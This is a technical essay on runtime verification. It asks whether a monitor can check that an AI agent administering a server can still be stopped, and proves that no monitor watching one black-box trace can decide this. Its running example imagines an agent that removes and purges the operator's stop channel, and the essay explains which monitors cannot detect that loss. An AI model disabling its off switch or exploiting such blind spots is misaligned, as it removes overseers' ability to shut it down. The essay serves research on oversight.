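# Monitoring at runtime whether an AI system can still be stopped: what one execution cannot show, and what models and safeguards add

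## Executions, possible futures, and the requirement that stopping stays possible

Runtime monitoring, or runtime verification, checks a computer system while it runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads the events that the system produces and reports when they break or satisfy a stated requirement. The most closely related technique, model checking, is done before the system starts. A tool takes a mathematical model of the system and examines every execution that the model allows. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that model checking needs a precise model, whereas a monitor covers only the execution it observes but works even on a black box, a system known only through the events it produces.

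That makes monitoring attractive for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as editing files or running commands. Nobody has a precise model of how a language model picks its next action. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) counts systems run by machine-learned components among those that people understand too poorly to model-check.

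Several recent designs for AI agents rely on people always being able to stop the agent. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assumes a halt action that is available in every state and hands control to a human. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), a supervisor must ensure that the agent can still reach some final state, in which it has finished the task, declined to act or passed the task to a person. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that runs cloud jobs on a budget, under a contract that reserves the money and time a shutdown would take. The requirement that stopping stays possible concerns what could still happen, including futures that never come about, rather than what the agent does, and a monitor observes only one course of events.

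### An agent on a server

Suppose an agent administers a server, and a human operator can send the agent a stop command over a dedicated channel. The agent can change the server's permissions, and therefore the channel. The server has five states.

| State | Situation | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | stop channel live | work → s0; edit → s1; stop → off |
| s1 | agent editing permissions, channel still live | undo → s0; stop → off; remove → s2 |
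| s2 | channel removed | work → s2; restore → s0; purge → s3 |
| s3 | channel removed, nothing left to restore it from | work → s3 |
| off | stopped for good | none |

In the example, the operator issues stop and the agent takes every other step. The agent need not be malicious. While tidying up access rules, it could remove the channel because it looked unused, and later purge the backup that held the old settings.

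The table describes a transition system, which is a set of states with labelled steps between them and a starting state, here s0. An execution begins in s0 and follows one step after another. The sequence of events it produces is a trace (one can equally record the sequence of states). "Edit, undo, work, stop" is a trace of the server, and so is "work" repeated for ever. Everything that follows assumes that a system in a state with an available step will eventually take some step, a convention that van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) call progress in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*. Without it the server could freeze in s0, and no claim that something eventually happens would hold of any system. An execution that reaches off ends there.

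A trace records one execution. The computation tree of s0 shows every possible execution from that state, each as one path through the tree. Its root is s0, and it has a branch for each possible step. The first three branches lead to s0, s1 and off. The two live states, s0 and s1, each branch three ways again, so the second step adds six nodes, one of which is s2. State s3 first appears after three steps, along the path edit, remove, purge. The tree is infinite, although the server has only five states.

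### Always, eventually, possibly

Some requirements, called linear-time properties, concern a single path. Each execution meets or breaks them regardless of what other executions the system might have had. Most can be written with two operators. F p, "eventually p", holds of an execution if p is true in some state along it, and G p, "always p", holds if p is true in every state along it. Other requirements, called branching-time properties, concern the tree. They are written by putting a quantifier over paths, either A for "on every future" or E for "on some future", in front of F or G. AG p means that p holds in every reachable state, and EF p means that p eventually holds on some future. *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) defines CTL*, a language in which either quantifier may stand before any linear-time statement. The more common logic CTL is a fragment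 of it that contains all the formulas needed here.

The two views of time are easy to confuse because ordinary words serve for both. In a note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, an early paper on the subject, Leslie Lamport recalls a seminar of about 1978 at which people struggled with a new temporal logic in which a thing is not always true exactly when it is eventually false. Along a single path this equivalence is straightforward, and for the same reason "not never" means "sometime". On a tree of possible futures, "the server will not never stop" may mean only that some branch reaches the off state, while "the server will sometime stop" means that every branch does.

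With these operators the requirement takes one line. Intervention preservation is

AG EF off

or in words: from every reachable state, some future leads to off. Van Glabbeek and Höfner use the same pattern under the name of an AGEF property: a set of good states qualifies if it can be reached from every state that is itself reachable from the start. Here the good set has one member. The negation is worth spelling out too. The requirement fails exactly when some future leads to a state from which no future leads to off.

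The server can reach off from s0 or s1 with a single stop, and from s2 with restore followed by stop. It cannot reach off from s3, where the only step is work, which leads back to s3. Since the sequence edit, remove, purge leads from s0 to s3, the server violates AG EF off.

The system violates the requirement before the agent has done anything, because AG EF off is about the whole tree of possible executions from s0, and that tree contains the bad branch whether or not the agent ever takes it. The execution "work, work, stop" ends as the operator wished, but the system still violates the requirement. Whether the system satisfies AG EF off is therefore a separate question from whether stopping is still possible from its current state. The states from which stopping is still possible form the recoverable set. For the server, this set consists of off, s0, s1 and s2, and the system satisfies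 the requirement only if no execution can leave it.

### Three requirements that sound the same

"The system eventually stops" is written F off and required of every execution. The server violates this requirement because an agent left alone may work in s0 for ever. A perfectly controllable server would violate it too. If purge is removed from the table, AG EF off holds, since off can be reached from s0, s1 and s2, but an execution can still work in s0 for ever if nobody asks it to stop. Nobody wants to require a server to stop eventually. For a state like off, which the system cannot leave, this requirement is also stronger than AG EF off, because if every execution ends in off, then off remains reachable throughout.

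Assuming fairness would let us replace "stopping stays possible" with "stopping will happen", but the assumption is risky. Van Glabbeek and Höfner define strong fairness of transitions as the assumption that any step available again and again on an endless execution is also taken again and again. They prove that, under this assumption, a goal in a system with finitely many states is certain to be reached if and only if it is an AGEF property. Probabilities have a similar effect. If every step has a positive probability, whatever its value, the server without purge ends in off with probability 1. (With purge it need not: if all available steps are equally likely, a run from s0 ends in off with probability 8/9 and gets caught in s3 with probability 1/9.) Van Glabbeek and Höfner illustrate the problem with Bob, who keeps calling Alice. At every moment Alice either picks up or does something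 else, such as eating an apple. Fairness implies that they will talk, but Alice may have broken up with Bob and may never pick up. They accept fairness in special cases, such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable line, but regard it as unwarranted by default. The same objection applies to an operator who does not want to stop the server or an agent that does not want to restore a channel.

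"Every stop request is followed by a stop" is G (request → F off). The server satisfies this requirement. We assume throughout that a stop command takes effect at once wherever the channel is live, so in any trace the event stop leads straight to off. The trace "edit, remove, purge, work, work, …" also satisfies the requirement, because it contains no request. Once the channel is gone, the operator may press the button, but no command arrives. If we added an event for pressing the button without effect, the requirement would fail on executions where the operator presses it in s3. It would still hold on executions where the operator never tries, even if the agent has lost its off switch.

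The requirement "the stop command is enabled in every state" comes closest to AG EF off. A step is enabled in a state if it is available there. Leaving aside the state off, this requirement is stronger than AG EF off, because off is always reachable if the stop command is always available. The server violates it at s2, one step before s3, the state that causes AG EF off to fail. If purge is removed, the system satisfies AG EF off but still violates the stronger requirement, because stop is not enabled in s2. This difference matters in practice when a team replaces the stop channel during maintenance and no stop command works for a short period. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the team can end that period.

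### Enabled now, or possible later

The last requirement differs from AG EF off in kind as well as in strength. Lamport stated this difference, which depends on the notion of a safety property. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, it is a linear-time property for which every violating execution has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning after which no continuation satisfies the property. A good prefix is a finite beginning after which every continuation satisfies the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In the standard formal definition, it has no bad prefixes, so every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

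"Stop is always enabled" is a safety property in this sense, at least for someone who can see the states. Whether stop is enabled depends only on the present state, and an execution that enters s2 has broken the requirement whatever happens next. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, remarks that saying an action can always occur just means that it is always enabled, which is a safety property. He defines "always possibly" differently, relative to a specification Π, which fixes the executions a system may have. Something is always possible for Π if every finite beginning ρ of an execution has a continuation τ such that ρ followed by τ is an execution of Π and the thing happens somewhere in τ. In the server example, ρ = "edit, remove" can be continued with τ = "restore, stop". After "edit, remove, purge", Π allows only endless work, so stopping is not always possible for Π.

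That definition uses Π twice, first to say which beginnings count and then to say which continuations count. The second use is the important one, because whether an execution has kept stopping possible depends on which other executions the system has. A linear-time property cannot capture this dependence, as two variants of the server show. The first variant removes purge from the table, and AG EF off holds. The second also removes restore, which leaves work as the only action in s2, so s2 is a trap and AG EF off fails. Yet every execution of the second variant is also an execution of the first, since an agent that can restore the channel can also choose to work in s2 forever. Any linear-time property that all executions of the first variant satisfy must therefore hold for the second as well. AG EF off holds only for the first, so no linear-time property is equivalent to it.

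The same example shows engineers a risk of removing behaviour from a system. Doing so never breaks a linear-time requirement that the system already met, but it can make something impossible that was possible before. Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026), written by a formal methods consultant, notes that two widely used specification tools, Alloy and TLA+, have no built-in operator for possibility. Users can still check whether x can happen by asking the tool to prove that x never happens and seeing whether the proof fails, but no such trick exists for checking that x is always possible. The consultant's favourite example of why this property matters is a computer that its owner cannot shut down because the settings program keeps interrupting.

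In a commentary on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport writes that one never wants to assert possibility properties as correctness properties of a system, and gives the example of a cash machine. People say it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money, but it is possible to get money out of the machine without having an account, if a meteorite hits it. The customer wants the right sequence of buttons to produce the money. Lamport accepts possibility only as a check on the model. If a model of the cash machine did not allow anyone to press the button, the model would be wrong.

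This argument is convincing for a cash machine but applies only partly to the server. For the server, "the right buttons produce the money" becomes "every stop request is followed by a stop", and the server can satisfy that condition after losing its stop channel, because no request can then arrive. Lamport can ignore this case because a cash machine does not remove its own buttons, so a model in which nobody can press them would be wrong. For a server in s3, that model is correct. The meteorite example does raise a valid objection, though. If a way to off that depends on sheer luck counts as "possible", then AG EF off is too easy to satisfy, and one has to ask who would bring about the stop.

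### Who has to bring the stop about

In s2 the channel is gone, and the server stops only if the agent restores the channel. EF off still holds in s2 because some path leads to off, regardless of whose steps it contains. This is the cooperative reading, in which stopping counts as possible even if it needs the agent's help. On this reading, the recoverable set consists of off, s0, s1 and s2, as computed above.

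On the operator reading, stopping counts as possible only if the operator can bring it about whatever the agent does. This excludes state s2, because restore is the agent's action and the agent can keep working in s2 forever without the operator being able to prevent it. The recoverable set shrinks to off, s0 and s1.

Logicians have a notation for this. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) gives the motive: where autonomous agents are involved, people usually want to know who can steer the system in a given direction, which the plain branching-time logics cannot express. Alternating-time temporal logic, ATL for short, adds an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for a group C of participants. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, in the words of *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), states that C "has a strategy enforcing the temporal property"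 ψ, whatever the others do. The operator reading of the requirement is thus

AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F off

where the cooperative reading has AG EF off. ATL covers both, because it contains CTL: *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) obtains CTL's "on every future" and "on some future" from ATL's operators by letting the group be empty. The cooperative reading amounts to asking what operator and agent could achieve if both of them wanted to stop.

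Whether s1 is recoverable depends on the assumption that a stop command takes effect at once. In s1, the agent may be about to remove the channel when the operator sends stop. If the command takes effect first, the operator can force the server off, so s1 belongs to the recoverable set. If commands take a few seconds to arrive and the agent can remove the channel in less than one, s1 is not recoverable on the operator reading, and with a slow enough line neither is s0. The example assumes immediate effect for simplicity, but real stop channels may be slower.

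In this server, the operator's recoverable set happens to consist of off and the states in which stop is enabled. If the operator had a second way to stop the machine, such as walking to the server room and pulling the plug, s2 and s3 would also be recoverable on the operator reading, even though no stop command works in either. The operator's strategy would then take several steps instead of one, but it would still count as long as nothing the agent does could block it.

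The choice of reading depends on which failure is the concern. The cooperative reading is reasonable for a maintenance script that might leave the channel down by mistake, because its next run will restore the channel if someone asks. The operator reading is needed for an agent that has its own reasons to keep working, or that just never gets around to restoring the channel. The choice also affects how early someone must intervene, because the point of no return is the purge step under the cooperative reading and the remove step under the operator reading. With five states, either set can be read from the table, but computing it for a larger system takes a model and an algorithm.

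### What a monitor may conclude

A monitor reads a trace as it grows and may at some point give a verdict, satisfied or violated. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) set out two conditions that most accounts share. The monitor must base its verdict on a finite part of the trace, which is all it ever observes, and the verdict is irrevocable however the trace continues. Bauer and colleagues add a third value, inconclusive, for when the monitor has not yet reached a verdict. They argue that a monitor with only two values would mislead its users, who need to know whether a requirement is settled or a violation may still occur.

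A monitor is sound if every verdict it gives is true. Aceto and colleagues require soundness, but a monitor that never gives a verdict is also sound, so completeness matters too. A monitor is violation-complete if it eventually rejects every execution that breaks the requirement, and satisfaction-complete if it eventually accepts every execution that meets it.

Asking for both kinds of completeness at once asks too much. If an execution may end at any point, then the empty trace, before anything has happened, is already a possible complete execution, and a monitor that is complete in both ways must accept or reject it immediately. Since the verdict is irrevocable, it then applies to every trace whatever. Aceto and colleagues conclude that only requirements that hold always or never have such monitors. When every execution goes on for ever, a few more qualify, such as "the first event is edit",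 which one event settles. For most purposes the useful standard is the one-sided one. A requirement is monitorable if it has a monitor that is sound and complete for violations, or one that is sound and complete for satisfactions. (Aceto and colleagues call this partially monitorable.)

Three patterns show where the boundary runs. In each case the monitor sees the events of the server but does not have the table.

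The first property is "a bad state is never reached", with s3 as the bad state. The event purge shows that the system has reached s3, so a monitor that rejects as soon as it reads purge is sound and misses no violation. It can never accept, because however many events have passed without a purge, the next event could be a purge. This is typical of safety properties.

The property "a good state is reached", with off as the good state, is the opposite case. The monitor accepts when it reads stop, but it can never reject, since an agent that has worked for a year may still stop tomorrow. After a purge, a reader of the table can see that the agent can no longer stop, but the monitor cannot detect this without the table. Properties whose satisfaction always shows after finitely many events are called guarantee or co-safety properties.

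A sound monitor can never reach a verdict on "the agent does some work infinitely often", because after any finite trace the agent might work for ever or might never work again. No finite trace is therefore a good prefix or a bad one. Achilleos and colleagues cite requirements of this form as ones that a monitor cannot check. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, show the same for the pattern "every request is eventually acknowledged". Any finite trace can continue with nothing but requests, which breaks the requirement, or with nothing but acknowledgements, which satisfies it. "Every stop request is followed by a stop" has the same form. A monitor for it needs a deadline such as "within five seconds", which turns the requirement into a safety property and lets the monitor detect a late stop as a violation.

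Amjad and colleagues call the question of what "monitorable" means "murky" and arrange several definitions in a hierarchy. Aceto and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a failure never occurs and success eventually comes. A monitor can reject an execution after a failure. But it will never catch an execution that has neither failures nor successes, and it can never accept any execution, because a failure may still follow a success. The requirement is therefore not monitorable by the one-sided standard, though it is under laxer definitions that require only that some verdict always remains possible.

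The definitions so far cover verdicts on executions. A verdict on a branching-time property is about the system, so the definitions have to change. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) calls a monitor sound for such a property if its verdicts are correct for every state of every transition system. A sound monitor can therefore reject a trace only if every system able to produce that trace violates the property. A monitor is violation-complete if every system that violates the property can produce at least one trace that the monitor rejects. A sound monitor can no longer accept some traces and reject others, because a single system could produce both an accepted and a rejected trace, and the two verdicts on that system would contradict each other.

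Some branching-time properties, which are claims about the whole tree of executions, pass this test. A single observed purge refutes "No execution of this server ever purges", and a single observed stop proves "This server can stop". AG EF off combines the two forms by putting a "some" inside an "every", and no sound monitor for it is violation-complete or satisfaction-complete.

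## Why no monitor can decide it from one execution

In the lecture slides *Temporal logic, CTL*, Tripakis (2019) uses "it is possible to recover from any fault", a requirement similar to AG EF off, as an example of one that a single behaviour cannot settle. For a black box, the limit is stricter than this example suggests, because a sound monitor can never give a verdict on AG EF off, whatever it observes and however long it waits.

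### Two systems with the same traces

The server variants with and without restore showed that no linear-time property is equivalent to AG EF off. Gordon gives a similar proof in lecture slides, using a two-state model and a one-state model whose only path is also a path of the two-state model. But in both pairs, one system can produce traces that the other cannot, so someone who watched long enough might tell them apart. The systems P and Q below have exactly the same traces.

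| System | State | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| P | p0 | a → p1 |
| P | p1 | work → p1; stop → off |
| Q | q0 | a → q1; a → q2 |
| Q | q1 | work → q1; stop → off |
| Q | q2 | work → q2 |

Step a could be, for example, an update to the server's configuration. In Q the update sometimes breaks the stop channel, but the log entry is the same whether or not it does.

An execution of P produces a and then either works forever or works some number of times, possibly none, and stops. Q can produce all of these traces through q1. Its other state, q2, adds no new ones, because it produces only "a, work, work, …", which q1 can also produce. P satisfies AG EF off because off is reachable from both p0 and p1, but Q violates it because Q can reach q2, from which off is unreachable.

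A system satisfies a linear-time property if all its traces do, so P and Q satisfy the same linear-time properties. The course slides *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) give the textbook theorem behind this, which states that two systems have the same traces exactly when they satisfy the same linear-time properties. The theorem covers systems without end states, so it would apply to P and Q if off had a step back to itself. The textbook's example is a pair of drinks machines. One takes a coin and then delivers soda or beer at random. The other has a button for each drink and blocks one of the buttons at random once the coin is in. In both machines, payments and drinks alternate forever. *Emergency kit for CTL* (Laroussinie, 2025) uses a pair much like P and Q, in which the second system has an extra dead end, to prove that linear-time logic cannot express AG EF p.

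More powerful ways of describing traces do not help. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies conditions on a system's whole set of traces. These conditions, called hyperproperties, can express security policies that no condition on single traces captures. But P and Q have the same set of traces, so no hyperproperty separates them. Even an observer who had recorded every trace the system could produce would not know whether it was P or Q.

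All this assumes that the observer sees events. Lamport's method for proving from traces that something is always possible is sound and doesn't contradict the result. It needs the system's specification and traces that distinguish q1 from q2. Lamport defines "always possibly" through the continuations that the specification allows, so the answer depends on what the traces record. The method would wrongly approve Q if it were applied to event traces, because "a, work" can continue with "stop" in Q. It gives the right answer for sequences of states, because no continuation of "q0, q2" reaches off.

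P and Q differ in their branching. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and keep doing so from the states they reach. Laroussinie gives the proof of Hennessy's theorem that, if every state has finitely many successors, two systems satisfy the same CTL formulas exactly when they are bisimilar. When Q moves from q0 to q2, P can only respond by moving to p1. P can stop from p1, but Q cannot match that step from q2, so the two systems are not bisimilar.

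Q depends on one event leading to two different states. In a deterministic system, where each event leads from a given state to only one state, the full set of traces determines whether AG EF off holds. It holds exactly if every trace that has not yet stopped can be continued to a stop. A monitor, however, has only one trace.

### Neither verdict is safe

If a monitor has no information about a system beyond the events it reads, its verdict depends only on the trace, so after a trace t it must give the same verdict for every system that can produce t. A sound monitor therefore can't give a verdict on any trace of P, because Q produces the same traces and either verdict would be false of one of the two systems. For any other trace, one can construct a system that produces it and makes the monitor's verdict false.

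Suppose the monitor rejects after some trace t, and let S be any system that can produce t. Form a new system from S by adding a step stop → off to every running state (any state except off) that lacks one. The new system keeps all of S's steps, so it can also produce t, and the monitor rejects it too. Since off is now one step away from every running state, the new system satisfies AG EF off, and the rejection is false.

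The server can produce the trace "edit, remove, purge, work", but so can a different server with a second stop channel that the agent cannot touch. A monitor without the table has only the label "purge", not what the event does, so it cannot distinguish the two servers from this trace.

Now suppose the monitor accepts after t, and assume for the moment that S is still running at that point. The rival this time should behave like S up to the end of t and then be able to lose its last way to stop. Redirecting a step of S directly may not work, because t may have used that step earlier. After "work, edit, undo" the server is back in s0, but if work in s0 led to a trap, the server could not have produced "work, edit" in the first place. So the path has to be unrolled first:

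1. Give each position along t its own copy of the state that S occupies there, and link the copies by the events of t. All other steps from a copy lead into the original S, as before.
2. At the last copy, let work lead to a new state, trap, whose only step is work back to itself. If the last copy had no work step, add one.

The new system is unchanged up to the end of t, so it can still produce t, and the monitor accepts t. After one more work step, though, the system can no longer be stopped. It therefore violates AG EF off, and the monitor's acceptance is wrong.

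If t ends in stop, no event can follow, so the change goes one copy earlier, at the state in which the operator stopped the system. There, stop still leads to off, so t remains possible, but work would have led to the trap. So even "work, work, stop" does not justify acceptance. The operator pressed the button and the server stopped, but a third work might have disabled the button for good.

So a sound monitor for AG EF off on a black box never gives a verdict. This holds on any reading of "possible", because in the first construction the operator can stop the system from every running state without the agent's help, and in the second the operator and agent cannot stop it even together once it is in the trap. Knowing that the system is deterministic would not help either, because neither construction adds nondeterminism to S.

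Even an observer with unlimited memory and computing power who saw the whole of an endless execution could not decide AG EF off. That observer could decide "every stop request is followed by a stop". Ordinary monitors fail on that property only because they must judge after finitely many events. AG EF off also depends on steps the system did not take, which the execution does not show. The argument against rejection applies to an endless trace unchanged. To rule out acceptance, we can unroll the whole path and, at its first copy, let some event other than the first event of the trace lead to the trap.

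The argument depends on the system being a black box to the monitor, because the monitor must be unable to rule out the rival systems. A model of the system can rule them out, and observing several executions can sometimes rule out some of them.

### Which requirements have monitors at all

AG EF off is one case of a general result. In *On Verifying Hennessy-Milner Logic with Recursion at Runtime*, Francalanza, Aceto and Ingolfsdottir determine exactly which branching-time properties have a monitor that is sound and complete for violations or for satisfactions. They use a logic that describes a state by the steps available from it. The formula tt holds in every state and ff in none, and ∧ and ∨ stand for "and" and "or". Two further operators concern single steps:

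- ⟨α⟩φ holds in a state if some step α leads from it to a state where φ holds.
- [α]φ holds in a state if every step α leads from it to a state where φ holds. It also holds if no step α is available.

⟨stop⟩tt means that stop is enabled, and [stop]ff means that it is not. The logic expresses "eventually" and "always" with two forms of recursion, min X.φ and max X.φ, in which the variable X stands for the whole formula. In a system with finitely many states, one can compute both in rounds. The computation for min starts with no states and keeps adding those where φ holds, taking X to be the states found so far. The computation for max starts with all states and keeps removing those where φ fails, taking X to be the states that remain.

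Let W be the set of all events except stop. Aceto and colleagues allow sets inside the step operators, so that ⟨W⟩φ means that some step in W leads to φ, and [W]φ that every step in W does. A running state can then reach off exactly if it satisfies

min Y. (⟨stop⟩tt ∨ ⟨W⟩Y)

which means that stop is available now or some other step leads to a state from which this holds again. On the server, the first round finds s0 and s1. The second adds s2, because restore leads to s0, and the third adds nothing. The whole requirement AG EF off becomes

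max X. (min Y. (⟨stop⟩tt ∨ ⟨W⟩Y) ∧ [W]X)

The outer part follows only steps in W, because nothing more is required after a stop. To compute it on the server, we start with all states and first remove s3, which cannot reach off. (The state off is also removed, but this has no effect because no step in W leads there.) We then remove s2 because purge leads from it to s3, s1 because remove leads from it to s2, and finally s0 because edit leads from it to s1. The starting state has been removed, so the server violates the requirement.

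Francalanza and colleagues single out two fragments of the logic, sHML and cHML. In the grammars below, bars separate the forms a formula can take.

sHML: θ ::= tt | ff | [α]θ | θ ∧ θ | max X.θ | X

cHML: π ::= tt | ff | ⟨α⟩π | π ∨ π | min X.π | X

The fragment sHML covers requirements that certain sequences of events are impossible. For example, the formula max X.([purge]ff ∧ [V]X), where V is the set of all events except purge, means that no execution contains purge. Its monitor rejects when it reads purge and otherwise keeps reading. The fragment cHML covers requirements that some sequence is possible, such as the formula for reaching off. That formula's monitor accepts when it reads stop.

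Francalanza and colleagues give an algorithm that turns every formula of either fragment into a sound monitor, which is complete for violations if the formula is in sHML and for satisfactions if it is in cHML. They also prove that the fragments are maximal, meaning that any formula of the full logic that has a monitor of either kind is equivalent to a formula in one of the two fragments.

The proof of maximality reverses the translation, turning monitors into formulas. Suppose φ has a sound monitor that is complete for violations. A sound monitor that can reject some trace never accepts any. Each of the few building blocks of such a monitor corresponds to an operator of sHML. A rejection becomes ff, ending without a verdict becomes tt, waiting for event α becomes [α], a choice between two monitors becomes ∧, and a loop becomes max. The systems that violate the resulting formula are exactly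 those the monitor can reject, which are also exactly those that violate φ, so the two formulas are equivalent. A dual translation turns monitors that accept into formulas of cHML.

The formula for AG EF off belongs to neither fragment. cHML lacks its outer operators, max, ∧ and [W], and sHML lacks its inner operators, min, ∨ and ⟨ ⟩. Each half has a monitor by itself, but the nested formula does not. Francalanza and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smaller example. No monitor can check that two events are both available in the current state, because once the system has taken one, the monitor cannot go back and see whether the other was possible. AG EF off has the same problem at every state along the path.

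A formula outside both fragments may be equivalent to one inside, so syntax alone does not prove the point. For example, [purge]ff ∨ ff uses a forbidden combination of operators but means the same as [purge]ff. The two constructions above show that AG EF off has no such equivalent. If a system violates an sHML formula, some trace shows the violation, and adding steps to the system leaves that trace in place. But adding stop steps can make a system that violates AG EF off satisfy it, so no sHML formula is equivalent to it. A system that satisfies a cHML formula still satisfies it after steps are added, whereas adding a step into a trap makes a system violate AG EF off, so no cHML formula is equivalent to it either. For other formulas, Francalanza and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether an equivalent formula exists in the fragments.

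The theorem also covers "Stop is enabled in every state", a requirement that looked easier and is a safety property for someone who sees the states. Francalanza and colleagues consider nearly the same requirement for a server that answers requests and shuts down on a close command. A variant of their server can silently turn into one that no longer offers the close step, yet it has the same traces as the original. The requirement that close is available after any number of answered requests has no monitor of either kind. A team that replaces AG EF off with the stronger requirement that stop is always enabled gains nothing if its monitor still sees only events.

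### Whether the system can still be stopped now

An operator deciding whether to intervene may only need to know whether the server can be stopped from its current state, which is EF off evaluated at that state. If the system satisfies AG EF off, the answer is yes at every moment, so a single justified no would prove that the system violates the requirement. A yes does not prove that the system satisfies it. For example, a stop still works in s0, although s3 is only three steps away.

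A monitor's answer about the present is sound only if it is true of every state that any system could be in after the observed trace. Until a stop occurs, the answer yes fails this test because some system produces the same trace and ends in a trap, as Q may after the single event a. The answer no also fails, because another system produces the same trace and offers a stop in every running state. Francalanza and colleagues prove the simplest case, the formula ⟨α⟩tt. A monitor can accept the formula on reading α. A system that can do nothing violates it, but to catch that system the monitor would have to reject before any event, and it would then also reject systems that can do α.

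Only the event stop changes this. Once it occurs, the system is in off, so off is reachable, and every earlier state on the path must also have been able to reach off. On the operator reading, the event shows only that the operator could stop the server in the state where the command took effect. In "edit, remove, restore, stop", for example, the server must have been stoppable in s2 with the agent's help, but the operator alone could have done nothing there.

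A monitor watching a black box can therefore confirm that the system can be stopped only when it actually stops, and can never confirm that it can't be. By the time the system stops, the operator no longer needs the confirmation. Until then, a log of only work events is no evidence either way, because a thousand of them look the same in q1 as in q2 if nobody has tried to stop the system.

### Do weaker definitions rescue the requirement?

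One might reply that the standard is too strict. Completeness for all violations or all satisfactions is a lot to ask, and a monitor that catches some violations could still be worth running. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) credit the notion of monitorability to Pnueli and Zaks, whose definition does not ask for completeness. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues show that it has two readings:

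- A requirement is informatively monitorable if it has a sound monitor that reaches a verdict on at least one trace.
- It is persistently informatively monitorable if it has a sound monitor for which a verdict remains possible after every finite trace.

The persistent version matches Bauer and colleagues' definition. They call a finite trace ugly if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict, and they require that there be no ugly traces.

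Both versions cover more requirements because they guarantee less. "A failure never occurs and success eventually comes" meets the persistent version, although its monitor can't report the violation in an execution with neither failures nor successes. The merely informative version guarantees even less. Adapted to the server, an example from Amjad and colleagues is "the agent works infinitely often, or its second event is edit". A monitor can accept if the second event is edit, but after "work, work" it can never reach a verdict.

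These definitions apply to requirements on traces, and Amjad and colleagues leave their branching-time counterparts to future work. For a requirement on systems, the natural counterpart of a bad prefix is a trace that only violating systems can produce, and the counterpart of a good prefix is one that only satisfying systems can produce. The two constructions show that AG EF off has neither, so every trace, including the empty one, is ugly, and the requirement fails even the informative version. Amjad and colleagues describe the linear-time requirements that meet this version as the largest class for which monitors can be of any use.

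If we no longer require that a monitor can ever reach a verdict, the only remaining condition is soundness, which means that any verdict it gives must be correct. AG EF off then has a sound monitor, but so does every other requirement, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound.

The remaining option is to give up soundness. Bauer and colleagues proposed RV-LTL, a linear-time logic that gives a final verdict where one is justified. Otherwise it gives a presumptive verdict, judged as if the execution ended now, which the next event may reverse. Amjad and colleagues show how arbitrary presumptive verdicts can be, using the requirement that a light be on infinitely often. A light that alternates between on and off for ever meets this requirement, but the presumptive verdict depends on whether the observation ends with the light on or off.

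RV-LTL cannot express AG EF off, but a monitor could imitate its approach by treating the observed trace as the system's only possible behavior. The computation tree then has a single path, and AG EF off holds if and only if that path ends in off. The presumptive verdict would be "violated" until the server stops and "satisfied" from then on. The operator would learn only whether the server has stopped, which is already in the log.

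## What more observation would add: many executions, visible states, refused actions

A monitor that reads one trace of events misses the system's other runs, the states behind the events, and the steps that were available but not taken. The proof that such a monitor can never determine whether AG EF off holds relied on these gaps. Engineers can fill some of them. Most servers already keep logs of earlier runs, and a team can build a server that reports its state or the commands it would accept.

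### Many runs of the same system

Achilleos and colleagues study a monitor that watches repeated runs of the same system, each from its starting state. The monitor gives no verdict during a run. Instead, it adds any trace that could help prove a violation to a history. After each addition, a separate analysis checks whether the history as a whole proves a violation. If it does not, the monitor waits for another run.

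Their example is a server that can receive a query, service it, allocate memory or close the connection. One requirement is that a server able to receive a query cannot close at that same point:

[receive]ff ∨ [close]ff

No single run refutes this requirement, because a trace that begins with receive doesn't show whether the server could have closed instead. But if one run begins with receive and another with close, the requirement is false, because both runs started in the same state, which must therefore allow both events.

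The next requirement is harder. After receiving a query, a server that can service it should not be able to allocate more memory:

[receive]([service]ff ∨ [allocate]ff)

The traces "receive, service" and "receive, allocate" show a violation of the requirement only if receive is deterministic, or at least leads to equivalent states. Otherwise, receive may have led to one state that could only service and another that could only allocate, and such a server meets the requirement. Achilleos and colleagues therefore mark every event as deterministic or not. These marks are assumptions about the system that the monitor does not check.

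The analysis itself is a small proof system. It starts with the whole history, the requirement, and a flag set to true, and takes the requirement apart by these rules:

- To refute [α]φ, keep only the traces that begin with α, delete that first event, and refute φ with what remains. If α is not marked deterministic, set the flag to false.
- To refute φ ∧ ψ, refute either part.
- To refute φ ∨ ψ, refute both parts. This rule applies only while the flag is true.
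- To refute max X.φ, put the whole formula in place of X and continue.
- ff is refuted as soon as any trace is left, even an empty one.

When the history consists of the traces "receive, service" and "receive, allocate", deleting receive from each leaves "service" and "allocate". If receive is deterministic, the flag is still true and the rule for ∨ applies. The trace "service" then refutes [service]ff and the trace "allocate" refutes [allocate]ff, so the analysis rejects the server. If receive is not deterministic, the analysis ends without a verdict.

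The same method can find a race on the server with the stop channel. The formula [edit]([stop]ff ∨ [remove]ff) requires that after an edit, a stop and a removal of the channel are never both possible. If edit is deterministic, the traces "edit, stop" and "edit, remove" together refute it. The team then knows that in s1 the agent could remove the channel before the operator's stop command takes effect, which matters if stop commands take a few seconds to arrive.

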